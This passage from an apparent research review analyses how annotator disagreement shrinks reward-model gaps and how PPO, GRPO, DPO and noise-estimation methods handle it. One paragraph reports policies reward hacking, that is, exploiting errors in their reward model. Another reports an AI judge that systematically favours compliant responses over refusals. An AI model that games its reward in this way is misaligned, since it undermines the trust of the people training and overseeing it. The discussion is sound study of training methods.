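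Training procedures differed enough to affect the size of the gaps. Zhang and colleagues trained for up to ten passes through the data and kept the best checkpoint. Fang and colleagues made two passes through the human datasets, and Halpern and colleagues made only one to avoid overfitting. Comparing contested and agreed pairs after each pass would show whether memorization matters, without requiring new votes.

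A shared style preference fits the results better. Suppose that a longer answer wins 88% of the votes on half of all prompts, because readers want the detail, and 50% on the other half, because readers disagree about how much they want. A network that has learned one preference for length would predict the pooled share of 69% on every prompt, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.8. The votes support a gap of 2 on the first half and 0 on the second. The network's average confidence would match the votes, but it would be equally confident on agreed and contested prompts.

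The same mechanism could make gaps larger on contested pairs. If annotators disagree about length mostly when one answer is far longer than the other, contested pairs will have the largest differences in length, and a general preference for length will give them the largest gaps. This could explain why pairs with strong preferences on both sides got bigger gaps than other diverging pairs, and why pairs with small gaps under Nemotron were less likely to be contested. Zhang and colleagues also found that length was the most common source of disagreement in the diverging pairs they read.

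*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) describes a related failure, in which reward models give different rewards to equally good responses. Even the best models do this, although they agree with 94% of the labels in the first version of RewardBench and 84% in the second. For example, a chatbot asked to name a 2019 Wimbledon winner could correctly name any of several champions, and a reward model should give all of these answers the same reward. The paper attributes the differences partly to biases in the ratings, which a model learns along with real quality.

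No one has directly tested whether style causes the missing shrinkage. One could test this by rewriting both responses in a pair to the same length and format without changing their content. If a general style preference is responsible, the reward gap should collapse on pairs where annotators disagreed because of style, but remain on pairs where they agreed and the responses differ in substance.

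A reward model is also constrained because it scores each response without seeing the other. Suppose that 73% of people prefer a short answer to a refusal and 73% prefer a long answer to the short one. Each preference corresponds to a reward gap of 1, so the gap between the long answer and the refusal must be 2, and the model must predict that 88% prefer the long answer. If people are actually evenly divided between those two, perhaps because the long answer includes dangerous details, no three rewards can fit all the votes. A language model that reads both responses together and estimates the vote share doesn't have this constraint. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) fine-tuned models of this kind to match whole distributions of votes, and they were better calibrated than either unmodified models or models whose probabilities had been corrected afterwards.

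### Pairwise calibration

Halpern and colleagues train several reward models and use only the sign of each model's reward gap, which shows which response it scores higher. Disagreement is therefore represented by the split among models instead of the size of the gap. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of models that score one response higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. If annotators split 70 to 30 on a pair, models with 70% of the weight should score the first response higher, and the rest should score the second higher.

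One paper proves that about 1/ε reward models are enough for an average squared error of ε, although finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt. Its practical method trains the first reward model on the observed vote shares and each later one on the remaining error. On four datasets, sets of two to four reward models usually matched the votes on held-out prompts better than the best possible single model that always picks a winner.

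On that benchmark, a single model that treats a 75–25 split as a certain win has a squared error of 0.0625 on that pair, however good it is otherwise. But an ordinary reward model can represent uncertainty with a small reward gap, and a gap of 1.1 would fit the same pair exactly. The experiment shows that a few reward models can represent disagreement that is lost when a model only picks a winner, but it doesn't show that a single reward model can't shrink its gaps in the right places.

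### Errors in both directions

The reward gap between two responses to a contested prompt can be too small or too large, depending on what the network learns and why people disagreed. If all the noise comes from carelessness, a network that fits the noise makes the gaps on noisy prompts too small. A network that doesn't distinguish noisy prompts from clear ones mispredicts the votes on both, but it correctly gives equal gaps to equal differences in quality.

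When people want different things, ignoring the disagreement does harm. In the example about length, the network scores the longer answer 0.8 higher on prompts where half the readers want the shorter one. If most disagreement on MultiPref came from carelessness, the reward model's flat confidence there would be helpful, but only by luck. If most of it comes from taste and interpretation, as Zhang and colleagues believe, the model is favoring some annotators' preferences over others'.

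### An experiment that could decide the matter

Existing human datasets can't show how much noise networks absorb, because nobody knows the true reward gaps. Fang and colleagues ran a simulation that comes close to what is needed. They used random lists of numbers to represent prompts and responses, gave each combination a known reward and noise level, and had simulated annotators vote. They reported how well the learned rewards correlated with the true ones, but not whether the gaps shrank as noise increased. The simulation also had no text, so there was no style that a network could carry over from one kind of prompt to another.

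In a version with real text, researchers could control the true gap by planting a set number of factual errors in each answer. Simulated annotators would vote with a noise scale of 1 on cooking prompts, 2 on travel prompts and 4 on legal prompts, with the same range of true gaps in each group. For a true gap of 2, a network whose rewards fully reflect the noise should learn gaps of 2, 1 and 0.5 on held-out cooking, travel and legal prompts. A network that ignores the topic should learn a gap of about 1.1 on all three. In a control condition, researchers would assign the noise scales at random instead of by topic, so no network could predict them.

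The same setup could test each explanation for missing shrinkage. Researchers could collect one vote on each of 100,000 pairs or ten votes on each of 10,000 pairs, and train on individual votes, majority labels or smoothed labels. If single votes are the problem, reward gaps should differ by topic only when pairs have several votes. If overfitting is the problem, the gaps should differ by topic early in training and then drift away from the true vote shares. To test for shared style preferences, researchers could make the simulated annotators favour long answers on cooking prompts and split evenly over length on legal ones, then check whether long legal answers still get higher rewards.

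## Which behaviours gain or lose weight in training

Trained reward models may shrink their gaps on noisy prompts only partly. To see how much full shrinkage could matter, take the three prompts from the earlier example again. The better response has a true reward gap of 2 on each, but annotators' noise reduces the learned gaps to 2, 1 and 0.5. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability and β is 0.5, the ideal policy's odds for the better response, exp(gap / β), are

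exp(2 / 0.5) = 54.6, exp(1 / 0.5) = 7.4 and exp(0.5 / 0.5) = 2.7

so it gets 98%, 88% and 73% of the probability. Someone who sends the muddled prompt gets the worse response 27% of the time, about 15 times as often as someone who sends the clear one.

A smaller β raises all three percentages, but the penalty then hardly restrains the policy on clear prompts, where the reward model can also make mistakes.

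In practice β is often much smaller than 0.5. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) gives 0.04 as the default in a popular training library. At that value even a reward gap of 0.5 produces odds of over 200,000 to one, so the ideal policy would almost always give the better response to all three prompts. But training usually stops long before the policy reaches that ideal, so with a small β, shrinkage matters mainly because it slows learning. When two responses are equally likely, the initial push towards the better one is proportional to the reward gap, so the policy starts moving four times as fast on the clear prompt as on the muddled one.

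### Small gaps and slow learning

Razin, Wang and colleagues study this effect in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) using *reward variance*, the spread of rewards across a policy's own responses to a prompt. For two equally likely responses, the variance is a quarter of the squared gap between their rewards, which gives 1, 0.25 and 0.06 on the three prompts. They prove that rewards rise slowly if the average reward variance over the training prompts is low, however accurately the reward model ranks responses. Their lower bound on training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so a variance 16 times smaller makes the bound 2.5 times longer.

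Their experiments support this. They trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, with several reward models and used a separate, high-quality reward model as the ground truth. One reward model ranked every pair correctly but separated responses much less than the others did, and it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses.

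The researchers compressed the rewards on all prompts, not just noisy ones, and their theorem concerns the average over the training set. Neither the experiment nor the theorem directly shows how clear and muddled prompts differ in their influence on the policy within one training run. However, the proof builds on an earlier result that each prompt's gradient approaches zero as that prompt's reward variance does. A policy should therefore learn less from muddled prompts in the same number of steps.

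Larger gaps between rewards don't always lead to better policies. Among the public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested, training against the one with the highest reward variance increased that model's reward the most, but the model was inaccurate and didn't produce the best policy.

### Which procedures keep the shrinkage

*Best-of-n selection* leaves the policy unchanged. The system generates n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. This depends only on the order of the rewards, which shrinkage preserves. If both responses are equally likely and n is 4, the user gets the better one 94% of the time on all three prompts. Errors that reverse the order, as when most annotators miss a mistake, still make the system favour the worse response.

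*Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, samples responses and computes each one's *advantage*, which is how far its reward exceeds the expected reward for the prompt. It then makes responses with positive advantages more likely. Engineers often divide the advantages by their standard deviation across a batch of many prompts. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) notes that this global scaling, unlike per-prompt scaling, does not adapt to each prompt. Dividing every advantage by the same number leaves the three gaps in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, so PPO preserves the shrinkage.

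*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning models, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Halving all the rewards on a prompt halves the top and the bottom of this fraction, so the advantages stay the same. With two responses, as Vojnovic and Yun point out, the advantages are always +1 and −1. They also work out where training settles when a prompt has two possible answers and the groups are large. The result depends on β, the reference probabilities and which answer has the higher reward, but not on the size of the reward gap. With β = 0.5 and equal reference probabilities, the better answer ends up with 95% probability on all three prompts.

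GRPO therefore undoes the distortion if noise is the only reason for the small gaps. Standard GRPO would also cancel deliberate changes, such as enlarging the rewards on noisy prompts to compensate for careless annotators, or reducing them on contested prompts out of caution. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that multiplying the rewards for all responses to a prompt by the same factor also multiplies their standard deviation by that factor.

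Some variants drop the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this as the main difference between GRPO and Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), which only subtracts the group mean. The size of the gap then matters again. Applying Vojnovic and Yun's equations without the division gives the better response 89%, 81% and 71%.

Direct preference optimization keeps the shrinkage in its implicit reward. If it fits the annotators' vote shares exactly, it raises the log-odds of the better response by the standardized gap divided by β, which gives the same percentages as the ideal RLHF policy. It has no intermediate step where engineers could rescale the rewards, though they could vary β by prompt.

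| Procedure | Gap of 2 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 responses | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Ideal policy for PPO and DPO | 98% | 88% | 73% |
| GRPO, large groups | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| GRPO without the division, large groups | 89% | 81% | 71% |

All rows except the first use β = 0.5. The last row differs from the PPO and DPO row because GRPO's penalty behaves like a KL divergence with the policy and the reference model swapped. Vojnovic and Yun show that both using the ordinary KL penalty and dropping the division gives the usual RLHF solution.

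Shrinkage can also affect which prompts engineers train on. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* that a prompt can produce only a small DPO update if the predicted preference probabilities for pairs of the policy's responses are all close together. They suggest using a reward model to select prompts where these probabilities vary widely. In one experiment, training on the top 10% of prompts gave better results than training on the full dataset. But a reward model that has learned the noise in annotators' labels predicts close to 50% for every pair on a noisy prompt. Selecting prompts this way would tend to discard noisy prompts, including hard medical or legal questions on which the policy most needs training.

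### When a small gap is mostly error

GRPO's division is an imperfect solution because a small gap can also mean that two responses are equally good and the reward model scored them slightly differently by chance. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes each learned reward as the true value plus an error. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every prompt the same total weight, whether its rewards differ because of quality or because of error.

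Suppose the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 on every prompt. Error then makes up about 1% of the variance in rewards on the clear prompt, where the two responses are 2 apart, and 14% on the muddled prompt, where they are 0.5 apart. If the two responses are equally good, all of the variance is error, and GRPO still updates the policy as strongly as it does on the clear prompt. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the random error in GRPO's updates that is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance. Other things being equal, the bound for a gap of 0.5 is 16 times the bound for a gap of 2.

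*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a Bradley–Terry reward model, with and without the division. Removing the division raised the model's win rate from 57.0% to 61.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions. On creative writing prompts from another benchmark, it raised the win rate from 61.1% to 68.1% and made the responses slightly more varied. The division made little difference on mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards. These results fit the explanation that the division amplifies errors in learned rewards. However, an AI judge decided the wins, and the paper did not compare prompts on which people agree with prompts on which they disagree.

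The division can also be useful. *GDPO* (2026) reports an experiment in which small models learned to use software tools and received one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. The right format appeared in 76% of outputs with the division and in none without it, a failure the paper attributes to unstable training. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found only small differences among GRPO variants when training a billion-parameter model on school mathematics. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) tested the division on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of international opinion survey questions. It made no clear difference with groups of two and made results slightly worse with groups of four. Whether to keep the division seems to depend on the task, and none of these experiments varied how much annotators disagreed.

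### Reward models that diverge only under PPO

If the size of reward gaps matters, reward models that rank responses about equally well should do about equally well in best-of-n selection but could produce different policies when used for training. Fang and colleagues found this pattern with three reward models trained on MultiPref: a Bradley–Terry model with soft labels, another with majority labels, and a Gaussian model that predicts a mean and a spread. They used each to choose the best of up to 64 responses from a one-billion-parameter Llama model and to train that Llama model with PPO. A larger public reward model, UltraRM-13b, scored the results.

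The majority-label, Gaussian and soft-label reward models performed similarly in best-of-n selection. Under PPO, the scores of policies trained with the majority-label and Gaussian models soon fell, while those of the policy trained with the soft-label model held up better. Fang and colleagues attribute the fall to reward hacking, where a policy learns to exploit errors in its reward model.

Majority labels produce larger reward gaps, which may have let the policy move too far. Enlarging every gap has the same effect as lowering the KL coefficient β, and the paper lists only one value for it, 0.02. Raising β for the majority-label model might have removed the difference. The Gaussian model also used soft labels, so replacing vote shares with majority labels can't explain its decline.

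PPO also tests a reward model on different text than best-of-n selection does. Best-of-n only uses responses the original policy would write, while PPO gradually produces unusual ones. Two reward models can rank ordinary responses equally well and make different mistakes on unusual ones, even if their gaps are the same size. The experiment used one small policy and a reward model in place of human judges, and it reported only averages over all prompts. It suggests that best-of-n results can miss problems that appear under PPO, but it doesn't show that noisy prompts caused them.

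### Correctness that only experts can see

Researchers have rarely measured how annotator disagreement changes particular behaviours in trained policies. Some effects follow from the formulas, given assumptions about the annotators. Others are conjectures because they depend on assumptions nobody has checked.

Calculation suggests that training puts less weight on correctness when many annotators cannot recognise it. In the number theory example, the correct answer's learned reward was 1.5 higher than the wrong answer's when all annotators were informed, 0.04 higher when 30% were, and 0.14 lower when 20% were. With β = 0.5 and equal starting probabilities, the ideal policy gives the correct answer a probability of 95%, 52% and 43%, respectively.

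With GRPO, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the gap is positive or negative. A gap of 0.04 would raise the correct answer to 95%, while a gap of −0.14 would raise the wrong answer to 95%. A small change in the share of informed annotators would be enough to switch the outcome. Engineers can avoid this problem where a program can check the answers, as in much of mathematics and coding. The risk is greatest in fields such as medicine and law, where checking an answer requires an expert.

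### Clarifying questions

Training may discourage clarifying questions, though this is a conjecture. When a prompt is ambiguous, a response can guess the intended meaning or ask about it. Annotators who share the guessed interpretation see a useful answer and may find a question unnecessary, while those who read the prompt differently would rather have been asked. This disagreement reduces the difference in learned reward between the two responses, and the difference may favour the guess if most annotators happen to share its interpretation.

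A small reward gap does more harm to a rare behaviour than to a common one. Suppose the reference model asks a clarifying question in 1% of its responses to an ambiguous prompt, and asking is better. With β = 0.5, a gap of 2 would raise that share to 36%, but a gap of 0.5 would raise it to less than 3%. Sampling makes this worse, because 92% of groups of eight responses would contain no question, so PPO and GRPO would rarely have one to reward.

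Zhang and colleagues have related evidence about *AI judges*, language models used to evaluate other models. On underspecified prompts from an existing dataset, the judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several readings and 6.94 to responses that asked for clarification. Among the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests scored by an AI judge, they found six ambiguous ones on which a model had asked for clarification. That model lost on five of them.

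These results don't show what a policy learns from human votes. They would matter directly for training if engineers used such judges to label preference pairs. Even then, it may be better to cover several readings of a short question, but to ask for clarification when each reading requires a long answer.

### Refusing and complying

If annotators split evenly between refusing and complying with a request, a Bradley–Terry model that fits the votes gives both responses the same reward, and the ideal policy keeps the reference model's probabilities. If the reference model refused 90% of the time, the policy would too. Earlier stages of training therefore determine the refusal rate, and the annotators' even split doesn't make the policy neutral.

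It is less clear whether real reward models behave this way, since they often assign very different rewards to two responses that people disagree about. Guo and colleagues use "How to hack a computer?" as an example of a prompt with strong training signals, because responses range from harmful instructions to refusals. Their example holds if the reward model scores one kind of response much higher than the other, but the signal would be weak if the model has learned that annotators are split.

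Zhang and colleagues tested an AI judge on pairs where one response complied, the other refused, and the annotators had disagreed. The complying response won 68.4% of the time, lost 18.4% and tied 13.2%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 38 pairs, so the exact figures are uncertain. On the WildBench prompts with the same kind of disagreement, the judge chose the complying response every time. Refusals that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of their comparisons, while those that plainly stated an inability to comply lost 71%.

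This bias was measured in a judge, so it doesn't establish that annotator disagreement makes policies more compliant. But an engineer who uses such a judge to choose between two policies would tend to pick the more compliant one, whatever the policies had learned from the reward model.

### Tone and political balance

The closest measurements on trained policies are of toxic and insensitive language. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. Raters gave different scores to the same response in 85% of cases. The researchers then used DPO to train seven language models on the ratings, combined in different ways, and had another model score the results.

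| How the ratings were combined | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings kept | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One random rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping all ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries information about safety. But keeping all ratings provides more training examples, and requiring agreement removes most of the data. Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer because both give one label per response. Even so, with about three raters and five possible scores, many responses may have had no majority. The experiment shows that how disagreement is handled changes a policy's behaviour, but the researchers didn't measure reward gaps or noise scales.

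The choice of raters also affects how a model behaves. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 points less toxic than those trained on men's. These results concern tone, not whether a model takes political sides.

Disagreement may also change how much training favours politically and morally balanced answers, but this is a conjecture, and the direction of the effect depends on how strongly people dislike the other side's views. Suppose half of the annotators lean left and half lean right, and all of them value an answer that argues for their own side at 1, a balanced answer at 0 and one that argues for the other side at −3. The balanced answer is better than either one-sided answer by 1 on average, but it wins only 61% of the votes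 against each, so the learned reward gap is 0.45. If the three answers start out equally likely and β is 0.5, the ideal policy gives the balanced answer a probability of 55%, compared with 79% if the gap were 1.

If 70% of annotators take one side, the one-sided answer they prefer beats the balanced answer with 53% of the votes, even though the balanced answer is still better on average. PPO and DPO would then slightly favour the majority's side, and GRPO would strongly favour it. Annotators who value even-handedness for its own sake would change these results, but their number would have to be measured.

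### Format, length and fluency

Within a single prompt, noise alone doesn't make policies drift towards whatever is easy to judge, because it shrinks the weights of fluency and accuracy equally. Fluency gains on accuracy only if annotators can see fluency but not accuracy, as in the number theory example, where the gain is derived.

Habits a policy learns on one kind of prompt can carry over to another because it uses the same parameters for every prompt, but whether a behaviour gains weight across prompts this way is a conjecture. Under PPO, clear prompts change the policy more than noisy ones. If fluent, well-organized answers win most of the votes on clear prompts, the policy may adopt that style everywhere while learning little from noisy prompts about the substance that matters there. One could test this by training two policies with the same rewards, rescaling the reward gaps on noisy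 prompts for only one of them, and comparing how style and accuracy change.

Annotators can easily notice a trait and still disagree about whether it is good. Zhang and colleagues found that they often disagree in this way about long answers. Grammatical errors and garbled text are more likely to be traits that nearly everyone notices and dislikes.

### When a small gap is right

So far a small gap has mostly looked like a loss, but on contested prompts there is a good case for it. One reason is caution. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and found that they gave widely different rewards to the same answer about who created Superman. They propose a KL penalty that is stricter where the reward is uncertain. If R is the estimated reward and σ² its variance, the ideal policy becomes

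policy probability ∝ reference probability × exp(R / (βσ²))

so an uncertain reward moves the policy less. In simulations where some rewards were much more uncertain than others, this method earned the same average return as the ordinary one, but the standard deviation of the returns was 0.04 instead of 0.13. Bradley–Terry shrinkage has a similar effect by accident.

Disagreement among annotators differs from uncertainty about the reward. If a million people vote and 62% prefer A, the share who prefer A is known almost exactly. Ten reward models trained on enough such votes would agree, so Banerjee and Gopalan's method would not make training more cautious. When each prompt has a single vote, disagreement and uncertainty are harder to separate, and a small reward gap is a sensible precaution. But staying close to the reference model is cautious only if that model behaves acceptably.

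The other reason is respect for plural views. Zhang and colleagues argue that a reward model should treat diverging pairs as ties or give the winner only a small advantage, because a large reward gap trains the policy to serve a single perspective. This seems right on matters of taste. If 62% of people prefer one style of poem and 38% prefer another, a policy that writes both is better than one that has stopped writing the second.

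A mixture helps less when people need a consistent policy. Each user gets a random draw from the mixture, which may not match what they want. Suppose annotators narrowly favour refusing a dangerous request, and the policy refuses it 73% of the time. If responses are independent, someone who asks five times has a 79% chance of getting at least one compliant answer. Zhang and colleagues note that developers may prefer a fixed rule, such as refusing whenever some users think the model should.

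The case for small reward gaps fails where experts know the answer. If most annotators can't tell a safe drug dose from a dangerous one, their split reflects their lack of knowledge, not the drug's safety. There is no minority view to respect and no reason to keep the dangerous answer in the model's mix of responses. The split is a poor measure of how much the dose matters, even if engineers often don't know in advance which questions have expert answers and overriding the votes gives power to whoever decides. Those concerns are reasons to ask experts and record their reasoning.

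A small reward gap can be defensible for one pair of responses to a prompt and wrong for another. For example, when a user asks what dose of an abortion drug to take, people disagree about whether a chatbot should answer, so a small gap between answering and refusing is defensible. But if the chatbot does answer, the right dose should score much higher than a dangerous one. A single noise scale for the whole prompt would shrink both gaps.

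## Estimating each item's noise from preference labels alone

Engineers need to know which prompts are noisy before they can enlarge the reward gaps on those prompts or deliberately keep them small. The cheapest way to find out is to estimate the noise from the preference labels they already have. But noise and a small difference in quality can produce the same votes, so every such method adds an assumption, and a wrong assumption can do more harm than the noise.

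### A mean and a spread for each response

A *mean–variance reward model* outputs two numbers for each response: an expected reward μ and a standard deviation σ, or spread. (With a subscript, σ is a spread, not the logistic function.) If people's impressions of A and B vary independently, Thurstone's law becomes

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Suppose μ_A is 3 higher than μ_B and the spreads are 3 and 4. The square root of 3² + 4² is 5, so A gets Φ(3/5), or 73% of the votes. Doubling the difference and both spreads gives Φ(6/10), which is again 73%. The votes therefore don't determine the unit of the spread, and that unit can differ between prompts. Swapping the two spreads also gives 73%, so the votes on a single pair don't show which response people disagree about more.

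A network could still learn something about spreads if one kind of response, such as jokes, had unpredictable results against many rivals. Fang and colleagues trained a model of this type on soft labels and found little benefit. After training on MultiPref, it ranked 73.2% of RewardBench pairs correctly, compared with 71.7% for a Bradley–Terry model. After training on HelpSteer3, it ranked 78.7% correctly, compared with 79.4% for Bradley–Terry. On PPE-P, the benchmark of human preferences, it did slightly worse than Bradley–Terry with both training sets.

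The means and spreads also stayed strongly correlated, which Fang and colleagues take as a sign that the model had not separated quality from disagreement. The correlation alone doesn't prove this, since people may really disagree more about bad answers than about good ones. But one would expect it if the network used both numbers for the same purpose. The network can predict a win more confidently by raising the winner's mean or lowering its spread, and both changes fit the votes equally well.

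Zhang and colleagues tested whether such models can detect contested pairs, a task on which single-reward models did no better than chance. They trained one version with a method from Siththaranjan and colleagues that treats the two responses' rewards as independent and uses only the winner of each vote. Its AUROC was 0.549 on MultiPref and 0.573 on HelpSteer2. With so few contested test pairs, the MultiPref result is hard to distinguish from chance. The model agreed with 53.3% of annotators' choices on MultiPref and 57.4% on HelpSteer2, while Bradley–Terry models trained on the same votes agreed with 64.8% and 67.8%.

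One possible reason is that when the model ranks a pair wrongly, it can reduce its loss by widening the spreads until the prediction is close to 50%. The wider the spreads are, the less each vote moves the means. Fang and colleagues' model didn't lose accuracy in this way, so the problem may be in how the network trains rather than in the formula.

A second version, which learned from graded labels instead of only binary ones, did better, with an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2 and no loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues assigned each label a fixed range of reward differences. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction is a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference. They also assumed that the two rewards rise and fall together when many annotators call a tie.

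The fixed bands set the scale for measuring the spread. Suppose A's mean reward is 1 higher than B's and the reward difference has a standard deviation of 1. The model then predicts ties 24% of the time and a significant preference for A 31% of the time. If both numbers double, A's reward is still higher 84% of the time, but ties fall to 12% and significant preferences for A rise to 60%. The label frequencies can therefore distinguish the two cases, as long as "significantly better" means the same on every prompt.

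A classifier that predicted the whole distribution of HelpSteer2's scores from 1 to 5 reached 0.648, but it also used more information than a choice between two responses. Zhang and colleagues' detector combined means and spreads, and they used 500 development pairs to decide how much weight to give the spreads. So even the version that learned only from which response won needed some pairs with several votes before it could flag contested ones.

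### Treating disagreement as flipped labels

Other researchers leave the reward as a single number and assume that some labels are wrong. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, describe annotation in two stages. An annotator first forms a preference according to the Bradley–Terry model, and then something such as a distraction reverses the recorded label with probability ε. If p is the chance of preferring A before any flip, the chance that the label favours A is

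(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the recorded label. The flip rate ε differs from pair to pair, and a small logistic model estimates it from the average length of the two responses, their probabilities under the language model, their implicit rewards, and the differences between the two responses on each measure.

In ordinary DPO, a label pushes the reward gap with force 1 − p, where p is now the probability that the model gives to the recorded winner. Xu and colleagues show that their loss multiplies this force by

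(1 − 2ε)p / ((1 − 2ε)p + ε)

At a flip rate of zero, the factor is 1. At a flip rate of 0.34, a label to which the model gives a probability of one half has about a third of its usual effect. At 0.5 the label has no effect, and above 0.5 it pushes in the opposite direction, because it is then treated as evidence that the annotator preferred the other response.

Unlike a large noise scale, a flip rate limits how often the better response can win. With a flip rate of 0.34, no response can win more than 66% of the votes, however much better it is. With a noise scale of 4, a response that is better by 12 wins 95%. A flip rate therefore suits annotators who sometimes click without reading, while a noise scale suits judgments that are hard but get easier as the difference between the responses grows.

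A single vote share is not enough to distinguish a small reward gap from a larger gap with frequent label flips. In the earlier example of the muddled prompt, 62% of annotators prefer the better response, which fits either a gap of 0.5 with no flips or a gap of 2 with a flip rate of 0.34. The choice between these depends on whether length and the other features predict mistakes.

Xu and colleagues prove that if the flip model is right, training on the flipped labels leads to the same best policy as training on clean ones. They also prove that if the model's clean preferences are right, the estimated flip rates quickly approach the true ones. But each result assumes what the other is meant to establish. In practice, the method trains the flip model during a warm-up period, then alternates between the flip model and the model of clean preferences. It relies on networks tending to learn general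 patterns before they memorize individual mistakes.

To test the method, the researchers removed close calls from UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by an AI model, and flipped some of the remaining labels. They then trained the small language model Pythia-1B and measured how often its implicit reward ranked clean test pairs correctly.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Best of four other methods | Flip model |
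|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |

The flip model did better with 40% of the labels flipped than with 10%. This can happen because the flips in this experiment followed a rule, and a method that discovers the rule can reverse them. Xu and colleagues chose the flips with a logistic model of the same general kind as the flip model, flipping every pair that it gave a flip probability above 0.8. The first row is closer to ordinary use. There, the gain in accuracy was smaller, and the trained policy's win rate was no better than with ordinary DPO (66.9% against 67.0%).

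Human disagreement may be much harder to predict, as it was among the HealthBench physicians.

The more basic problem is that a flip model assumes every comparison has a right answer. If 62% of people prefer one style of poem, the other 38% need not be mistaken. A flip model that treats a third of the votes as errors raises the reward gap from 0.5 to 2. With β = 0.5 and equal starting probabilities, the ideal policy would then write the majority's style 98% of the time instead of 73%. This is a practical concern with length, which Xu and colleagues use as a sign of error because long answers tire annotators, but people often disagree about length as a matter of taste.

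### Leaving out labels that don't fit

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SelectiveRM, a method that discards suspicious labels instead of estimating how likely each one is to be wrong. SelectiveRM learns from labels on single responses rather than pairs. Each label records whether a response's rating was above or below the dataset's average.

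*Optimal transport* is the mathematics of moving one pile of material into the shape of another with the least total work. SelectiveRM uses it to match labelled examples to the model's predictions. An example is easy to match to a prediction if the two texts are similar and the label agrees with the predicted value. Ordinary optimal transport has to match everything, including wrong labels, but SelectiveRM matches only a fixed fraction and leaves out whatever is hardest to match, typically a label that contradicts those of similar texts. The model then learns from the matches, and the process repeats. The best fraction was roughly one minus the share of wrong labels, a share that engineers rarely know.

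Pan and colleagues flipped labels in three datasets, trained a small network on top of a frozen reward model, and tested it on unaltered labels. Their method reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 with ordinary training to 0.063 on HelpSteer, and from 0.089 to 0.057 on a safety dataset. The best of 15 other methods scored 0.066 and 0.062. On HelpSteer, leaving out examples without comparing the texts reduced the error to 0.065, so most of the benefit came from ignoring labels to which the model assigned low probability.

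They also trained policies with GRPO, and an AI judge rated the policies' responses as somewhat safer on three benchmarks. Since GRPO cancels differences in reward scale between prompts, this improvement probably came from better rankings rather than more accurate reward gaps.

SelectiveRM assumes that correct labels agree with their neighbours more than wrong ones do. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that systematic errors could break this assumption. In the number theory example, the method would tend to discard the votes of the few annotators who spotted the mistake, because they would look like outliers. On questions of taste, it would remove the minority's votes. If it removed all 38 dissenting votes from a pair that split 62 to 38, the pair would look unanimous, and the remaining votes would not limit its reward gap.

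Estimates of how many labels are wrong have the same problem. Pan and colleagues used a tool that flags labels to which a trained model assigns a low probability, and it flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer, 39% of an Anthropic dataset and 48% of SHP, a large collection of human preferences. Two-way labels would carry almost no information if nearly half of them were wrong. Some of the flagged labels probably reflect tastes or circumstances missing from the model's input rather than mistakes.

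### Uncertainty that more labels would remove

A reward model can also be unsure because it has seen too few examples. Statisticians call this *epistemic* uncertainty, and they call variation that more data cannot remove *aleatoric*. For example, a reward model for mathematics problems may estimate how likely a half-finished solution is to end in the right answer. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes the usual way to get the training data, which is to let a policy finish the solution several times and record the share of successes. If 4 of 8 attempts succeed, the true rate could easily be 30% or 70%. After 4,000 successes in 8,000 attempts, the rate is almost exactly 50%, but nobody can predict whether the next attempt will succeed.

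Votes work the same way. When n annotators vote on a pair and a share p of them chooses A, the standard error of the learned gap is about 1/√(n p(1 − p)). For the three prompts with a true gap of 2, this formula gives the following results.

| Noise scale | Learned gap | Standard error, 25 votes | Standard error, 2,500 votes | Share choosing the other response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 12% |
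| 2 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 27% |
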